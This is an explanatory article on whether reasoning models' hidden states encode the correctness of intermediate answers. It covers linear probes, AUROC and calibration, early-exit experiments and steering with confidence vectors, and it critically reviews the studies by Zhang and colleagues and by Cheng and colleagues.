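# Answer-correctness signals inside reasoning models: what the hidden states encode and whether the models act on it

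## Reasoning traces, hidden states and what a probe measures

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. On a hard mathematics problem, the chain of thought often contains several complete answers, some of them wrong, before the model settles on one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* that a small classifier can predict from the model's activations which of these answers are right. Researchers disagree about what that means. The model may compute something like an estimate of its own success, which it may or may not act on. Or the classifier may have picked up something else that tends to accompany right answers, such as the easiness of the problem.

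### An example trace

Everything a reasoning model writes before its final answer makes up its reasoning trace. Here is an invented trace for the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 40 are multiples of 2 or of 5:

> There are 20 multiples of 2 and 8 multiples of 5, so the answer is 28. **(A)**
>
> Wait, I counted the multiples of 10 twice. There are 4 of them, so the answer is 24. **(B)**
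>
> Let me double-check by counting the numbers that are left out. 20 numbers are odd, and 4 of those end in 5, which leaves 16. 40 − 16 = 24, so the answer is 24. **(C)**

The letters mark three intermediate answers, each a complete answer at which the model could stop. The answer at A is wrong, and those at B and C are right. "Wait" typically signals backtracking, where the model goes back to revise or recheck its work. In the last paragraph, the model checks its own answer, which is called self-verification. To study what the network encodes about each answer, a researcher would record its activations at A, B and C.

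Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, count a sentence as an intermediate answer only if it arrives at an answer and the model could plausibly finish within the next couple of sentences. "Maybe the answer is 28" would not qualify. They applied this rule to three open 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks. Between 84 and 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, which the models stated about five to nine times on average. The invented trace, with its corrected mistake, therefore belongs to a minority. In most traces the intermediate answers are either all right or all wrong, so a classifier's examples of right and wrong answers come mainly from different traces.

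### Hidden states and layers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inside the network each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the step as

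$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention update. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, which in these models means earlier ones. The MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network within the layer) transforms each token's vector on its own.

A hidden state is the vector at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so it produces 32 hidden states at point A, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. Attention draws on earlier tokens, so the hidden state at B can contain information about the question, the discarded 28 and the reason for discarding it.

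### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's hidden states to predict a chosen label, without changing the model. To build a probe for correctness, researchers collect many traces, record a hidden state at every intermediate answer, and label each answer right or wrong. They then train the probe on most of the examples and test it on the rest. The correctness signal is whatever in the hidden states lets the probe succeed.

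The simplest kind is the linear probe,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The weights $w$ define a direction, and the score depends only on how far the hidden state lies along it. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token position, averages the hidden states using those weights, and classifies the result. It can gather information spread over a trace, but it can also more easily fit chance patterns in the data.

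That freedom matters because a flexible enough probe can compute the label itself from other information in the hidden states. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and measure its accuracy. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, did this with a classifier for true and false statements. It reached 86.4% accuracy on its training data with the real labels and 62.5% with shuffled ones, so memorising could not explain all of its success. Accuracy also depended heavily on the layer. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy on topics absent from the training data was about 83% at the middle layer and 71% at the last.

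A linear probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the hidden states may encode the information nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can extract it.

### Two ways to score a probe

Accuracy is a misleading measure of a probe when most intermediate answers are right. If nine in ten are right, a probe that labels every answer correct is 90% accurate but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore usually report AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

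Suppose a probe scores three right answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Calibration is a different property. A probe is well calibrated if, among answers it scores at about 0.8, about 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the mean score and the share of right answers when answers are grouped by score. For example, ten answers might fall into two groups of five. If the first group has a mean score of 0.9 and four right answers, its gap is 0.1. If the second has a mean score of 0.4 and one right answer, its gap is 0.2, and the ECE is 0.15. Real evaluations use more groups, often ten.

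A probe can have a high AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving all five scores in the AUROC example leaves the AUROC at 0.83, since the order doesn't change, but the average score is now 0.3 although 60% of the answers are right. A probe that gave all five answers a score of 0.6 would have no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.5. Both properties matter for early exit, where an outside rule cuts the trace short once the probe's score passes a threshold. The probe must be calibrated for a threshold of 0.9 to mean that nine in ten answers are right.

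### Four things a probe may predict

The label determines what a probe measures, and research on reasoning traces uses several labels that are easy to run together. For the invented trace they might look like this:

| What the probe predicts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the stated answer right? | no | yes | yes |
| Which answer will the model finally give? | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| How hard is the problem? (share of repeated attempts that succeed) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
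| How confident does the model say it is? (0 to 9) | 8 | 6 | 9 |

A probe can predict a model's final answer without any information about whether that answer is correct. If the model had stopped at 28, a perfect probe of this kind would have predicted 28. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports attention probes that recover DeepSeek-R1's final choice on multiple-choice questions from layers 20 to 60, at rates well above chance even before the reasoning begins. This is evidence about which answer the model will choose, whether or not it is correct.

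An answer decoded from a hidden state may be the model's final answer or just the one it is about to mention, because the state must also carry the information needed to write the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers and recorded hidden states just before it named a wrong candidate. A probe for the name about to appear was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe of the same design for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6%. On exam questions with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, and with a different type of probe, the final answer was instead the easier of the two to recover.

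Difficulty is a property of the problem, so its label is the same at A, B and C. But a probe that detected only difficulty could still predict correctness fairly well across many problems.

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being right. Researchers can estimate it from the model's words, its token probabilities or its hidden states. Cheng and colleagues measure stated confidence partway through a reasoning trace by interrupting the model after an intermediate answer and inserting an unfinished sentence about its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. They then average the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gives it as the next token. If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4, its stated confidence is 8.4.

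Models are often sure of wrong answers, as at point A. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) asked for confidence in whole solutions on a scale up to 5. Wrong solutions received 4.55 on average and right ones 4.87. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small model without special training for long reasoning, stated confidence separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.67, while a linear probe for correctness reached 0.95 on the same 200 problems. The model's hidden states therefore contained much more information about its errors than its stated confidence did.

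### Information that is present and information that the network uses

Suppose a probe detects very reliably at point A that 28 is wrong. The hidden state then contains information that correlates with the error, but this doesn't show whether later layers or later tokens use it. Similarly, a person can read a spreadsheet column that no formula refers to. Barez and colleagues caution that the information may be left over from earlier processing, and that the probe may be responding to some other feature that correlates with the label.

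*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) shows that an accurate probe can reveal little about a model's behaviour. The researchers gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong number. In all five set-ups, including one with extended reasoning switched on, a linear probe distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. But among the corrupted cases, the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the model would recover or finish with a wrong answer. One explanation is that the model does not use the signal. Another, which Goel and colleagues allow for, is that the signal is equally strong in every corrupted case, so it could not predict recovery even if the model used it.

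To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the hidden state and see what the model does next. For example, a hidden state might have only two numbers, $h = (3, 1)$, and a probe might have the direction $w = (1, 0)$, so the probe responds only to the first number.

Steering adds a multiple of some vector during generation: $h + \alpha v$. With $v = w$ and $\alpha = 2$ the state becomes $(5, 1)$. If the network uses this direction to decide when to stop, the model should now stop at a different rate. Ablation removes the direction instead,

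$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

which gives $(0, 1)$ and leaves the probe nothing to work with. Patching copies a value from another run. If the state in a second trace is $(-2, 4)$, patching its component along $w$ into the first gives $(-2, 1)$, and the researcher checks whether the model's behaviour moves towards that of the second trace.

These tests have weaknesses. If ablation changes nothing, the network may hold a copy of the information elsewhere. Steering may change behaviour through features other than the intended one, and patching depends on choosing the right layer and token. Still, a claim that a model uses its correctness signal needs this kind of evidence. *ChainSearch* (2026) objects that Zhang and colleagues did no steering, which leaves a gap in the evidence that reasoning models "know" when they are right.

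Psychologists who study self-assessment make the same distinction, using the terms monitoring and control. Monitoring is estimating how one's own processing is going, and control is changing that processing because of the estimate. A successful probe is at most weak evidence of monitoring.

### Earlier work on truth and self-knowledge

Linear probes predate reasoning models. Alain and Bengio proposed them in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a network contributes. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained language models at Anthropic to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. Their largest model did so on trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.864. Because it might have learned only how hard a question is in general, the researchers compared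 two models with different training data. Each model gave somewhat higher scores to questions that only it could answer than to questions that only the other could answer (0.463 against 0.408 for one model, 0.477 against 0.409 for the other), which suggests that the scores reflect a little information specific to each model. The researchers had retrained the whole network for the task, so the result is more about what a model can learn to predict about itself than about what its hidden states already contained.

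Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, neither modified the network nor used true/false labels. They completed each yes-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", then searched the hidden states for a direction that gave the two versions probabilities adding up to one, with one of them close to zero. Using this direction to answer questions gave 71.2% accuracy on average, against 67.2% for the models' own adjusted outputs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the objection that such a direction may not represent knowledge, since other prominent features can satisfy the same conditions. Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier with labels and tested it on topics it had never seen. Its accuracy averaged 71 to 83%, depending on the model, while asking one of the models directly gave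 results barely above chance. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) later tested a classifier of the same design on altered versions of the statements and concluded that such truth signals rely on superficial resemblance.

### Three views of the correctness signal

Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning models encode whether their intermediate answers are right but fail to use this information, so they keep reasoning after reaching the right answer. Cheng and colleagues argue that an internal confidence signal helps determine whether the model backtracks or commits to the answer it has just stated. Sceptics reply that the probes detect something other than correctness, most likely the difficulty of the problem.

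## The view that models encode correctness but do not use it

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer that is already right, which researchers call overthinking. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a gap between what the models encode and what they do. Co-author Chen Zhao said models have a sense of when they are right, but "they don't use it on their own".

Probe results support the claim that models encode correctness, but the claim that they do not use this information rests on one early-exit experiment and an argument about what its savings mean.

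### From traces to labelled answers

The researchers collected traces from six open models. Five are R1-Distill models, smaller networks that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces. Two of these are Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and three are Qwen models (1.5, 7 and 32 billion). The sixth, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

The problems came from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a hard American high-school contest) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles). For AIME, the researchers trained probes on problems from 1983 to 2024 and tested them on the 30 problems from 2025. No training set had more than 1,000 problems.

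To find the intermediate answers, they split each trace at its blank lines and began a new chunk at any paragraph containing one of seven expressions: "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" or "to confirm". They then gave the chunks and the reference answer to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, which extracted each chunk's result, if there was one, and marked it right or wrong. They merged any chunk without a result into the nearest chunk that had one. In the invented trace about multiples of 2 and 5, this procedure would cut before "Wait" and before "Let me double-check", giving three chunks that end at A (wrong), B (right) and C (right).

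For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the procedure produced 6,259 chunks from 1,000 training problems and 3,380 from 491 test problems. Chunks averaged 615 tokens.

### The probe and its weighted loss

The probe takes the last-layer hidden state $h$ at the last token of a chunk and computes

$$p = \sigma\big(\text{ReLU}(hW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\big),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. This is a small neural network with one hidden layer. The researchers tried hidden layers of 32, 16 and 0 units, and with 0 units the probe is simply linear. Out of the ten versions with the best validation accuracy they kept the smallest, and for 15 of the 24 pairs of model and dataset that was a linear probe.

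Right answers outnumber wrong ones in much of the data, so the training loss gives them a different weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w\alpha\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big).$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $w$ is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and $\alpha$ is a factor found by search. For Llama-8B on MATH, 77% of the training answers were right, so $w$ is about 0.3. The search gave $\alpha = 2$, so a right answer counted about 0.6 times as much as a wrong one.

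This kind of weighting distorts calibration. If 90% of the answers with a certain hidden state are right, the score that minimises the loss is $0.6 \times 0.9 / (0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.1)$, or about 0.84, which is too low. The distortion can't have been large in practice, because this probe had a calibration error of only 0.03 on the test problems.

### How well the probes predict correctness

For Llama-8B, probes tested on the dataset they were trained on had AUROCs of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. According to the paper's text, all such scores are above 0.7, but the KnowLogic score is not. Probes generally performed better on larger models, and the one for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored above 0.9 on AIME, though on only 104 answers to 25 problems.

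Zhang and colleagues also report ECE and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probe's score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For a score of 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

| Dataset (ECE / Brier) | Llama-8B | Llama-70B | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
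| GSM8K | 0.05 / 0.17 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.03 / 0.13 |
| MATH | 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.07 / 0.10 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| AIME | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
| KnowLogic | 0.07 / 0.23 | 0.03 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.06 / 0.21 | 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.03 / 0.15 |

The paper describes the probes' ECE as below 0.1, but three of the 24 values are higher (0.13, 0.13 and 0.14) and three more round to 0.10. Most of these are on AIME, where the test sets are tiny.

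Some of the good scores are also less impressive than they look. On GSM8K, the QwQ-32B probe has an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 83%, but it labels almost every answer as right. It identifies 99% of the right answers, but its macro F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, is only 0.49. On AIME, the Llama-8B probe's precision, recall and accuracy together imply that only about 12% of the test answers were right. Giving every answer a score of 0.12 would have produced a Brier score of about 0.10, against the probe's 0.11, though nobody could have known to use 0.12 in advance, since 35% of the training answers were right. On MATH, the probe for the same model does beat a constant score. About 70% of the test answers were right, so giving every answer a score of 0.70 would have produced a Brier score of about 0.21, against the probe's 0.14.

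### Transfer to other datasets

A probe might succeed by learning quirks of one dataset. The researchers therefore tested each probe on the other datasets as well, with these results for Llama-8B:

| Trained on (AUROC / ECE) | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
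| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

Probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME they still rank answers fairly well, but their scores no longer match how often the answers are correct, so a threshold that is safe on MATH would be unsafe on AIME. Probes trained on the mathematics datasets do poorly on the logic puzzles. Oddly, the KnowLogic probe ranks AIME answers as well as the probe trained on AIME, but has the worst calibration error in the table.

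How well the probes transfer between datasets varies by model. On GSM8K, the AUROC of QwQ-32B's MATH probe drops to 0.55, close to guessing, while Qwen-32B's reaches 0.89. The paper's transfer tables for the other five models all repeat Llama-8B's AUROCs of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.67 as the baseline. This looks like a copying error, so the raw transfer scores are usable, but not the listed gains and losses.

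### Comparison with a model that does not reason at length

To test whether the signal comes from reasoning training, the researchers trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model related to R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The chat model writes short solutions, so they used one hidden state per problem, taken from the end of the output. For a fairer comparison, they also scored the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone. The chat model's probe was much worse at classification and had larger calibration errors. The researchers suggest that training on long traces strengthens the encoding of correctness.

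The comparison is weakened, though, by differences in the probes' data. The chat model's probe had one training example per problem, against about six for the reasoning model, and it used hidden states that followed a short solution instead of several rounds of checking. A strong signal also isn't unique to reasoning models, since Yuan and colleagues' probe reached 0.95 on a small model without reasoning training.

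### Prediction before the answer appears

The hidden states may also contain information about an answer the model hasn't written yet. Using Llama-8B on MATH, Zhang and colleagues labelled every paragraph of a chunk by whether the chunk's eventual answer was right, and trained a probe on the hidden states at the ends of those paragraphs.

Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, about 69% at the halfway mark and about 74% at the 95% mark, and it peaked at 79%. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths, with a long flat stretch between them. Expected calibration error (ECE) reached its minimum of 0.03 around 60% of the way through, while the Brier score kept improving to the end.

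If about 70% of the test answers were correct, a probe that labelled every answer correct would have 70% accuracy. That is higher than the 65% at the first mark and about equal to the 69% at the second. The early probes may still be informative, because a weighted loss can lower accuracy on the common class to raise it on the rare one. AUROC is a better measure here, and it also rises towards the answer. The early signal might still reflect the problem more than the coming answer.

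### The early-exit experiment

To test whether the model makes full use of the correctness information in its hidden states, the researchers had Llama-8B solve the MATH test problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. They then went through each finished trace in order, cut it at the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold, and took that answer as final.

Suppose the probe scores the answers in the invented trace at 0.30, 0.88 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.85 ends the trace at B, with the right answer of 24, and saves the last paragraph, while a threshold of 0.9 saves nothing. If the probe had instead scored the wrong answer at A at 0.92, both thresholds would have ended the trace at 28, before the model could correct itself.

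| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 88.6% | none |
| Threshold 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Threshold 0.85 | 88.2% | about 24% |

The difference between 88.6% and 88.2% is about two problems in 500. The researchers also tried a rule that stops every trace after a fixed number of intermediate answers. At a threshold of 0.8, the probe gave 87.4% accuracy, while the fixed rule gave about 82.5% with a similar number of tokens. All these figures lie on a curve drawn from the test problems, but anyone using the method on new problems would have to choose the threshold beforehand.

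### From saved tokens to unused information

The conclusion that the model fails to exploit what it knows needs four premises:

1. At an intermediate answer, the hidden state contains information about whether the answer is right.
2. The model could draw on this information in deciding what to write next.
3. Stopping at the first answer with a high score saves many tokens and costs little or no accuracy.
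4. A model that drew on the information would stop there too.

The model does not stop there, so it must be leaving at least some of the information unused. The probing results support the first premise, and the early-exit experiment supports the third. Zhang and colleagues present the fourth as an ideal, saying that a model with well-encoded correctness information should stop once its confidence is high enough. They largely assume the second. Each premise has met an objection or is open to one.

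### Mostly right answers and familiar problems

Stopping early is probably not safe at just any point in a trace, because the fixed rule loses about five points of accuracy with the same number of tokens. It does so even though 77% of Llama-8B's training answers on MATH were right and most traces state only one distinct answer, as Cheng and colleagues found on other models. Both facts should help any rule that stops early. AUROC does not depend on the share of right answers.

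Because the fixed rule treats all problems alike, a probe could beat it by stopping early on easy problems and late on hard ones, without detecting anything about the particular answer. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, argues that a high AUROC across many problems cannot by itself show that a probe has information about the particular attempt, but leaves open whether hidden states at intermediate answers contain that information.

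Another worry is that the models saw the test problems during training. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri et al., 2026), which introduced the ChainSearch task, points out that MATH was public before these models were trained. The probe may therefore detect a memorised answer rather than an ongoing evaluation.

The best reply comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested memorisation directly by giving models the first 60% of each problem in the 500-problem MATH test set and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B, the base of the model in the early-exit experiment, did so in 3.8%. Neither model completed any AIME 2025 problem. Memorisation is therefore less of a concern for the early-exit result than for the Qwen results on MATH, and hardly a concern for the AIME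 probes. But the test covers only the base model, and the early-exit model could also have seen MATH problems in the R1 traces used to fine-tune it. Even so, memorisation would change the interpretation of the result more than the savings. A model that recognised an answer and still rechecked it would be overthinking, but the signal would no longer be evidence of self-evaluation.

### Whether the network can read what the probe reads

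Gemini labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference solution, and the probe's training then searched thousands of hidden-state dimensions for the pattern that best matched these labels. The model never receives the labels and has no similar feedback while it solves a problem, so it may never have learned to use the pattern that the probe finds.

In the study's defence, the probe uses the labels only during training. On a new problem, its only input is the hidden state, and in most cases a weighted sum of that state was enough to predict correctness. Any later layer could easily compute such a sum. The probe also transferred between GSM8K and MATH, so it is unlikely to have just stored the answers to its training problems. This shows that the network could easily learn to use the signal, but the study does not test whether it has, because it includes no steering. The tiny model that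 Nwadike and colleagues trained had a clearly decodable correctness direction, but steering along it did not reliably improve the model's reasoning.

Using the last layer makes the problem worse because, as Nwadike and colleagues object, the core computation is over by then. Later tokens attend to the layers below, and the last layer's output is used only to predict the next token. A defender can answer that each layer adds to the output of the layers before it, so the same information probably exists in lower layers, where later tokens can attend to it.

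The last layer is also an awkward place to look for unused information because the next token after an intermediate answer often determines whether the trace continues, as when it is "Wait". If the model gives "Wait" a higher probability after doubtful answers, its last-layer state will reflect this, and a probe could use it to predict that the answer is wrong. Part of the correctness signal would then be information the model already uses to continue the trace. Comparing the probe's direction with the output weights for "Wait" would be a simple first check.

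The signal may also be visible in the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models generate answers normally, ten simple features of the visible answer predict correctness as well as or better than probes of the hidden states. On that evidence, a successful probe cannot establish that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the text does. This weakens the claim that models have hidden knowledge more than the claim that they are inefficient, because a model can also fail to use signs of doubt or confidence in its own text.

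### One experiment on finished traces

The researchers applied their stopping rule only after the traces were complete. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is normally harmless. If a method doesn't alter the trace while monitoring it, it makes the same stopping decisions on a finished trace as it would live.

Two details complicate this defence. First, the researchers merged each chunk with no answer into its nearest neighbour, which a live system could not always do because it wouldn't know whether the next chunk would contain an answer. Second, a live model has to be made to stop. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the marker that normally ends a trace at points chosen by two early-exit methods. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and QwQ-32B resumed reasoning in roughly 16 to 34% of cases, depending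 on the model and method, while two other models did so in fewer than 3%. A system that printed the intermediate answer would avoid this problem, but one that asked the model to write up its solution might save less than the simulation suggests.

The experiment also covers only one model and one dataset. Later work shows that tokens can be saved with other models and datasets, but perhaps not without losing accuracy. *Thought calibration* (2025), which also used probes on hidden states, cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% on familiar data and up to 20% on other benchmarks. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) saved between 6 and 35% on three benchmarks unlike its training data, but lost up to 11 points of accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the Thought Calibration probes for newer models, accuracy on mathematics and science fell from 82.4 to 66.1% with gpt-oss-20b, and with Qwen3.5-4B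 it fell below what the model achieved without reasoning. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) used Zhang and colleagues' probe for the harder task of deciding in advance whether a model should reason, and with a 32-billion-parameter model the probe never saved more than 6% of tokens. Token savings are therefore strong evidence of unused knowledge only when accuracy does not fall.

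Finally, the researchers discarded any trace longer than 30,000 tokens when building the probing data. Nwadike and colleagues object that the 10,000-token limit in the early-exit experiment leaves more unfinished traces unexplained. In their own run of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, 56.7% of traces exceeded 10,000 tokens.

That figure comes from a different model on a much harder dataset. Llama-8B finished 491 of the 500 MATH test problems within 30,000 tokens, and the chunk counts suggest an average trace of around 4,000 tokens, so omissions are unlikely to have produced the main result. Including the unfinished traces could raise or lower the savings. They would rise if the model kept returning to a right answer until it ran out of tokens, which is the clearest example of overthinking. If it never reached an answer that the probe scored as likely to be correct, the probe would not stop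 the trace early, and the savings would fall. For AIME, where long traces are common, the reported probe scores describe only the problems that the model finished.

### Would a model that used the signal stop?

The argument also assumes that a model that used its correctness signal would stop as soon as the signal was strong, but that depends on what training has rewarded. Wu and colleagues describe the usual reward for models such as R1 as 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, an extra check carries no penalty, and it raises the reward whenever it leads the model to correct a mistake. Even at a well-calibrated score of 0.9, one answer in ten is wrong, so a model could represent that risk accurately and check again because of it. The model in the early-exit experiment was fine-tuned to imitate R1's traces, so it may also have copied their length,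 regardless of what its hidden states contained.

Supporters of the view can reply that the extra checks did not help, since at a threshold of 0.9, overall accuracy was the same whether the model stopped at the cut or continued. This is good evidence that the model uses tokens inefficiently. It is weaker evidence that the model does not use the signal, because a model that used it but required near certainty before stopping would also continue past the threshold.

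If a model ignored the correctness signal entirely, it would be no more likely to stop after an answer the probe scored high than after one it scored low, with other influences such as trace length held equal. The early-exit experiment does not make this comparison; it measures how many tokens an outside rule can save. The closest available figures are for stated confidence rather than a probe's score. Cheng and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between stated confidence and stopping, 0.15 across all intermediate answers and 0.22 within a trace. Neither correlation could have exceeded about 0.6, because stopping points are so rare.

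The paper states the claim in both a strong and a weak form. In the abstract, the models "fail to exploit" their notion of correctness, while in the discussion of the early-exit results they "fail to fully leverage" it. Savings of 19 to 24% fit the weaker form, since a model could already be using the signal to stop earlier than it otherwise would and still be able to stop sooner.

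## The view that internal confidence decides whether a model backtracks or commits

Cheng and colleagues propose that reasoning models act on their internal confidence, tending to backtrack when their confidence in an answer is low and to commit once it is high enough. Their main evidence comes from a vector fitted to the models' stated confidence. Adding it to the hidden states makes the models backtrack less, and subtracting it makes them backtrack more.

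### One answer, stated many times

The researchers collected four traces per problem, using up to 200 problems from each benchmark. The amount of repetition differed between their three models, one of which, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, also appears in Zhang and colleagues' study.

| Model | Traces with one distinct answer | Statements of it in those traces | Intermediate answers per trace, all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
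| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 5.7 |

On average, a trace states about eight intermediate answers, and about 87% of traces contain only one distinct answer. These figures exclude traces that ran past 32,768 tokens without a final answer, so they cover only problems where the model eventually gave one.

*First Try Matters* (2025) reports the same pattern: most of what models write after their first candidate answer reaffirms it.

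Since the answer rarely changes, something else must differ between the statements a model continues past and the one it stops at. Depending on the model, a backtracking word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" follows 52 to 62% of the earlier statements but no more than 2% of the last ones. Cheng and colleagues hypothesize that confidence rises in between. This fits poorly with the finding in *First Try Matters* that models recheck more on easier problems, where confidence should be high sooner and leave less to recheck.

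### From stated confidence to a vector

The vector starts from the stated confidence scores (0 to 9) that the researchers obtain by appending an unfinished sentence after each intermediate answer. They split the answers at the median score and draw 100 from each half. For each one they record the hidden state at the last token of the appended sentence. The confidence vector is the difference between the two averages:

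$$v_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{|M^+|}\sum_{p \in M^+} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M^-|}\sum_{q \in M^-} h(q),$$

where $M^+$ is the set of high-confidence answers and $M^-$ the set of low-confidence ones. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. If the high-confidence states were $(4, 1)$ and $(6, 3)$, their mean would be $(5, 2)$. If the low-confidence states were $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 2)$, their mean would be $(2, 2)$. The difference-in-means vector is then $(3, 0)$. The first number varies with confidence, and the second drops out because its average is the same in both groups.

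The researchers compute such a vector at two points in every layer, separately for each benchmark. To steer, they rescale it and add it to a hidden state:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\, n\, \frac{v_{\text{conf}}}{\lVert v_{\text{conf}} \rVert},$$

where $n$ is the average length of the hidden states at that point in the network. With $\alpha = 1$, the added vector is as long as a typical hidden state, which is a large change.

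For comparison, they built a commitment vector, which is the average hidden state at the last answer of a trace minus the average at earlier answers.

### Steering the next word

The first test changes a single hidden state at the end of an intermediate answer and measures the probability that the next token is a backtracking word. A parallel test steers the hidden state at the end of the appended sentence and measures stated confidence. Each model had 500 test answers, and about half were the last in their trace. The table gives the best result for each vector.

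| Model and vector | Backtracking probability, subtracting / adding | Stated confidence (0 to 9), subtracting / adding |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo, confidence | +0.36 / −0.22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo, commitment | +0.26 / −0.30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen, confidence | +0.42 / −0.22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen, commitment | +0.40 / −0.24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| R1-Distill, confidence | +0.40 / −0.34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| R1-Distill, commitment | +0.43 / −0.38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

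The study's strongest result is that the confidence vector transfers from one task to another. The vector comes from a question about confidence that never occurs in a normal trace, but it changes backtracking about as much as a vector built from the difference between stopping and continuing.

The reverse transfer fails, as the commitment vector barely changes stated confidence. When the researchers add the vectors, their effects look more similar, but only because stated confidence is already near the maximum of 9 for most answers. Among answers with low initial confidence, the confidence vector has a much larger effect than the commitment vector.

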